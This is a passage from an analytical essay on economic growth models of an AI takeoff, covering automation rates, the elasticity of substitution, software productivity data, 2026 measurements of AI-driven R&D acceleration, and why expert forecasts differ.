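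### How fast automation would have to spread

The weak-links formula gives an idea of how fast automation must spread to overcome bottlenecks, as it can in the model by Davidson and colleagues. Let h be the share of tasks that people still do and L the number of workers. If people are equally good at all these tasks and the work of machines becomes abundant, then

Y ∝ L·h^(−1/(1−σ))

Output rises as h falls because fewer tasks hold it back and the same workers can concentrate on those that remain. If h shrinks by x% a year, output grows by about x/(1−σ)% a year, plus any growth in the workforce or in people's skill at their tasks.

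Growth therefore accelerates only if x rises, which means that machines must take over a larger fraction of the remaining tasks each year than the year before. Output can become infinite at a finite date only if h reaches zero by then.

With σ at 0.3 and no growth in the workforce or its skills, steady growth requires these speeds:

| Growth of output per year | Share of the remaining human tasks to automate each year | Years for people's share of tasks to fall from 19% to 1% |
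| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1.4% | 212 |
| 5% | 3.4% | 86 |
| 10% | 6.5% | 44 |
| 30% | 17% | 16 |

Growth of 30% a year would require about ten times the historical pace of automation. If σ were 0.5, that growth would still require automating 12% of the remaining tasks each year. An error in σ therefore changes the required pace much less than it changes the one-off gains in the earlier table.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the speed of automation depends on the feedback between ideas and machines. If people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth explodes when

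(x/(1−σ) + p)/g > 1

where x is the initial rate of automation, p is how fast people get better at their tasks, and g is the initial growth of output. With σ at 0.3, p at 0.5% and g at 3%, the threshold for x is 1.75% a year. The historical rate, 1.7%, is just below it, and the computer industry's rate of about 4% is far above it.

Whether growth eventually explodes in the first simulation therefore depends on a difference smaller than any plausible error in ChatGPT's estimates. Even below the threshold, growth in this version would eventually approach 19% a year. But feedback this close to the threshold builds up extremely slowly, so growth is still only 2.5% in 2075.

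### Will people remain the weak links?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to how seriously each group takes weak links. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, thinks the dispute is mostly about when robots will be able to do general physical work. Once people are no longer the weak links, it stops mattering how hard it is to replace their work with more machine work.

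The blogger also doubts that past automation is a good guide to automation by AI. Earlier machines did particular tasks, so firms had to automate tasks one at a time, but what an AI system learns on one task can help it with others. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will keep some jobs, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building or looking after a confused dementia patient at night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth depends on.

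This is a strong objection to extrapolating the 1.7%, but it concerns what machines can do, and output depends on what firms use them for. If people's share of tasks fell from 19% in 2023 to 1% in 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks each year, roughly twenty times the historical pace. Firms would have to build the robots, install them and reorganise work around them. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after completing a 2005 desert race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. But cars face unusually strict safety requirements, and software can spread much faster.

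Removing people from production would leave other weak links. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be one of them, and energy supply can't expand as quickly as software.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Under the formula above, 5% growth would require automating tasks at twice the historical pace, and 10% almost four times. Their baseline is still a large break with the past and well above Jones and Tonetti's first simulation.

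### From lines of code to finished software

Estimates of σ from older machines may not apply to AI, so a direct measurement is valuable. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2026 with similarly active ones from a year earlier.

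They distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit it alongside the developer, and autonomous agents complete whole assignments alone. Adopting all three had these combined effects:

| Stage of production | Activity compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
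| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. People still have to review the changes, fit them together and decide when the software is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

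Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and interactive agents added another 20%. This suggests that autocomplete helped only with writing code, while agents also helped with later stages. More capable tools could therefore raise releases much further by taking over reviews, even if σ stayed at 0.25.

Counting releases may understate the benefit so far, because a release with ten new features counts the same as one with a single feature. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. Developers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would inflate the estimate of AI's effect. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying their method to coding tools without AI.

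Getting people to use the software is a further bottleneck. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more slowly in Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of these stores or on SourceForge, the study's fourth marketplace. Many of the extra apps may be poor. Good ones may also take time to find users, and faster coding doesn't shorten that time.

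## What the growth models imply for the speed of an AI takeoff

Depending on the model, AI could raise economic growth from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, or make the economy double every few weeks in the 2040s. This gap comes mostly from different assumptions about what limits growth, rather than about what AI will be able to do.

The table compares six kinds of model. It measures the warning each would give as the time growth takes to rise from twice its normal rate, when people would probably notice, to ten times the normal rate. For the world economy, that is a rise from roughly 6% a year to roughly 30%.

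| Model | Speed of takeoff | Time from twice to ten times normal growth | What sets the pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAP equation | an explosion after a long plateau | about 5 steps | the number of possible combinations |
| Limited search | a one-off rise, then steady growth | growth needn't get there | the cost of testing ideas |
| Hyperbolic growth | acceleration over decades | about 24 years | the size of the economy |
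| Successive exponential modes | a jump within a few years | less than a year | when the next mode starts and how fast it grows |
| Automated research | a singularity in about six years in one simulation | at most a few years | how fast ideas get harder to find, and how much work AI does |
| Weak links | 2.5% growth by 2075, or almost 10% by 2040 | more than ten years, if growth gets there | how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks |

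On a hyperbola, the growth rate equals 1/(ε × years left until the singularity). With Roodman's ε of 0.55, growth reaches 6% about 30 years before the singularity and 30% about six years before. In Hanson's example of a new growth mode, the extra growth rises at least fifteenfold in a year, so going from 6% to 30% takes at most ten months. The figure for the TAP equation comes from the variant in which the number of items grows by about 1% per step for about 210 steps before exploding.

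For automated research, the table uses the earlier calculation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in production. Output growth then starts at almost 10% a year and passes 30% after about three and a half years. But if AI companies used their best systems mainly for their own research, software could improve very quickly before output growth changed much. There would be little warning in economic statistics, so people would have to watch the pace of research.

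### How far history can serve as a prior

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson examined whether growth above 30% a year is plausible by 2100. He describes two ways to extrapolate from past growth. Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which suggests that growth will stay near that rate. Explosive growth seems more likely if we extrapolate from the past 10,000 years, over which the growth rate of world output has risen. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within decades.

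Davidson gives more weight to the steady trend for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and more weight to the accelerating trend over longer periods. A third option is to trust neither explanation and note only that growth has sped up greatly before, so it might again.

The probability this last argument supports depends on whether we measure time in years or in doublings of output, and we can't tell from history alone which to use. World output has doubled about 15.5 times since 10,000 BCE, and its growth rate has twice risen tenfold. If such jumps are equally likely in every year, the chance of another by 2100 is about 1%. If they are equally likely in every doubling of output, the chance is about a third, because growth of 3% a year would bring roughly three more doublings by then.

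Most economists would have given a much lower figure. In the best survey Davidson found, every expert was at least 90% confident that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century data, didn't ask about extreme outcomes, and didn't mention AI as a possible cause of faster growth. The experts also rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10 on average.

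Davidson argues that theory gives little reason to expect steady growth to last. In many models, growth is exponential only if one parameter has an exact value, and any deviation eventually leads to an explosion or a slowdown. The argument is weaker for the next 75 years than for the distant future, because a tiny deviation puts any singularity thousands of years away.

Davidson also discusses a model by the economist Pietro Peretto that needs no such exact value. In the model, new firms keep entering the market and spread research spending more thinly, which cancels out the acceleration. But this would require the number of firms to grow faster than the population, and many industries have become more concentrated. Davidson instead assigns a probability of about 75% to semi-endogenous growth, which implies that growth will slow as population growth falls, unless AI makes up for the shortage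 of researchers.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They put more emphasis on how AI could cause such growth. People could use extra output to build more AI workers, and rapid automation could itself raise output sharply. They considered nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. Even so, they concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that high confidence in it was unwarranted.

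The historical record is most useful as evidence that growth can accelerate when more output leads to more inventors. We can't tell from it whether or when AI will restore that link, so Roodman's median date of 2047 shouldn't be used as a forecast for AI.

### How much progress could fit into a year

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) divides the feedback into three loops. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or, together with robots, build more chips. For each loop, r is the number of times output doubles when total research or production effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

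| Loop | Estimate of r | Chance that it could sustain acceleration alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | about 1.2, with 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range | about 50% |
| Chip technology | about 4 | about 65% |
| Chip production | somewhat above 1 | about 80% |

Chip production has the highest probability, although its r is lower than chip technology's. Twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and chip factories, so r is about 1 even without better technology, and improving the robots raises it further. Scarce raw materials could lower it, but Forethought points out that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

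Forethought's estimate of r for chip technology starts at 5, which corresponds to the β of 0.2 from Bloom and colleagues. Forethought lowers this to 3 because human thinking makes up only part of chip research, doubles it to 6 because better chips also let developers train more capable models, and then lowers it to 4 because easy improvements run out. Only the starting value comes directly from data. If β for chips were 1, the same adjustments would give an r of about 0.8, which is too low for progress to accelerate without help from software.

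When loops operate together, their r values add up. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% when software and chip technology improve together, and 90% when all three loops operate. The chance that at least one loop could sustain acceleration alone would be 96.5% if the loops were independent, but they share some risks. For example, extra intelligence might not help much with research, which would weaken all three.

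These probabilities leave out regulation and any deliberate slowdown, and they don't cover how fast progress would accelerate.

The effect of r on speed is easiest to see for software. Suppose that efficiency doubled every nine months before automation, and that replacing human researchers with AI triples the pace at first. The first doubling then takes three months. With a fixed number of computers, the first year would bring this much progress:

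| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years of progress at the old pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.7 |
| 1 | the same | 3 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.71 times | no finite answer, because the singularity comes after 10 months |

In the first three rows, most of the gain comes from the initial tripling. A larger initial boost would also greatly increase the gain. If AI made research ten times faster at first, an r of 1 would give ten years of progress in one year.

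Davidson and Houlden allowed for uncertainty about the size of the initial boost, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that software alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten years into less than one.

Training time could keep progress below these figures. If each new model takes three months to train, a company can build only four generations a year, however many ideas its AI researchers have. Forethought suggests that developers could shorten training with better algorithms. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut a three-month run to nine days, but only if the company trained a model of the same ability. A company that used the gain to train a stronger model would still need three months.

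### What measurements found in late 2026

Researchers have begun to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined unpublished data. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

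Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks.

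METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the total speed-up is 1.9 times, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. But METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, so the speed-up so far comes from people working with AI.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic also redacted the details of the bottlenecks.

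Tests on individual tasks support the same conclusion. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. This is still exponential growth, so it doesn't by itself show a feedback loop. A tenfold longer horizon also doesn't mean a tenfold rise in research output.

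AI models do worse on tasks where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research includes many judgements that are hard to check, particularly about which questions to pursue, so these judgements are plausible weak links.

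Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested invention more directly by asking two models to develop a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models couldn't yet automate Epoch's own work, based on a separate test of 11 tasks such as designing graphics and drafting short articles.

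These failures are compatible with METR's estimate, because an assistant that writes code, runs experiments and finds errors can make human researchers much faster without inventing anything important itself. But the failures are evidence that the models Epoch tested were still some way from the full automation that the software loop needs.

Google DeepMind's results are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* says that in October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet in an interview that The News International published in November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

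Both statements could be true. If β for software is 1 and efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, research effort has to rise 2.5-fold a year to keep the pace constant. AI could supply much of that extra effort without speeding up progress. It's also possible that Google uses AI less effectively than Anthropic, or that the two companies' measures aren't comparable.

### Spending more or feeding back

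AI progress can speed up because of a feedback loop or because companies buy more computers, so a faster trend alone doesn't show that there is a loop. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) measures progress in "effective compute", the extra computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's algorithms.

Suppose a company increases its computing fourfold each year while its algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then rises 12-fold a year. If the company begins increasing its computing eightfold a year, effective compute rises 24-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, progress is 28% faster, although the algorithms are improving no faster than before.

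METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic. This rules out the simplest version of the spending explanation, but the acceleration could still have come from more spending on experiments, staff or training data, or from a burst of progress after a new technique.

A late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) argues that Anthropic's faster progress may come from a one-off gain that OpenAI made earlier. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained with reinforcement learning to reason through problems, and has been steady since. Few people thought that coding agents caused that doubling, since the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling about a year later.

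This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation, because a feedback loop should make progress keep speeding up, and both companies' data show only a single rise in the slope. But the timing also fits a real effect of AI, since coding agents became much more useful in late 2025, and METR saw internal evidence that outsiders can't examine.

Larger models may explain part of the apparent acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) finds that METR's published data fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On that reading, progress did speed up, but by less than METR's main estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the data from public models alone could reflect only a jump, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

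The growth rate of a total can rise even when the growth rates of its parts do not, and AI revenue is an example. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold, so total growth rose as Anthropic's share increased. World growth rises in the same way in Hanson's model when a faster mode overtakes a slower one.

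More revenue pays for more computers, so spending can also be part of a feedback loop. But that loop depends on customers and chip factories, and revenue can't grow 8-fold a year for long, because three years at that rate would multiply it by 512.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the software loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He considers METR's findings strong evidence for the first stage and weaker evidence for the other two.

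The second stage depends on whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. If labour and computing start out equally important and the elasticity of substitution σ is 0.3, unlimited labour can raise research output by at most 35%. If progress is proportional to research output, a speed-up of 1.7 times would require a σ of at least 0.44. METR's estimate is therefore evidence against very strict bottlenecks. But σ could still be 0.5, in which case unlimited labour would at most double the pace and the speed-up could soon stall.

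Like Chan and colleagues, Davidson says that progress may slow unless training runs keep getting larger. He thinks acceleration after full automation has become more likely but "could go either way". Even without acceleration, he expects automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

### Why forecasts differ by two decades

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier within a week of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

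The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments.

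The timing and wording of the question explain part of the gap. The panel answered in April and May, before METR published its findings. The panel's milestone also covers every non-physical occupation, including work that differs greatly from AI research and may need data that only people on the job have. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive years before AI reaches that milestone. But the AI Futures Project thinks AI could reach a similar milestone before 2028, so a large disagreement remains.

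Until recently, the AI Futures Project's own forecasts were later too. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The most bullish of the three still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

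The November forecasts therefore depend heavily on METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. If the total speed-up is 1.9 times, AI alone would speed up progress 1.7 times under that estimate, but only 1.2 times if it accounts for a quarter of the acceleration. METR calls the 80% estimate substantially uncertain.

Assumptions about bottlenecks can account for a gap of this size. Suppose that the panel's milestone is 24 years of progress away at the old pace, which puts it in 2050. Now suppose that AI increases research labour a thousandfold at once, while computing for experiments stays the same and the new pace lasts:

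| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Speed-up | Time to the milestone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 12 years |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 3 years |
| 1 | 32 times | 9 months |

Two people could agree on how far AI still has to go, yet one could expect the milestone in 2027 and the other in the late 2030s. If one of them also thought AI couldn't replace human researchers for another decade or two, their forecasts could be as far apart as those of the AI Futures Project and the panel.

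The value of β determines whether the new pace lasts. Suppose software efficiency doubled every nine months before the eightfold speed-up in the table. The first doubling after the speed-up takes about five weeks. If β is 2, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the fourth takes nine months and the pace is back to where it started. If β is below 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the three-year estimate is too long.

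Computing power matters for both forecasts because it drives progress even without a feedback loop. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and in the human workforce to slow, which would delay the point when AI can take over research. If companies keep buying computers at the recent pace, they could reach that point sooner and would have more computers for the experiments that might otherwise become the bottleneck.

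Published medians don't show which of these assumptions each panellist made. The next few generations of models should help narrow the disagreement, provided companies publish how fast their staff and computing grow. If Anthropic's gain was a one-time effect of reinforcement learning, its index should keep rising at about the present slope, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is driving a strong feedback loop, the slope should rise again even if computing and staff grow no faster than before.
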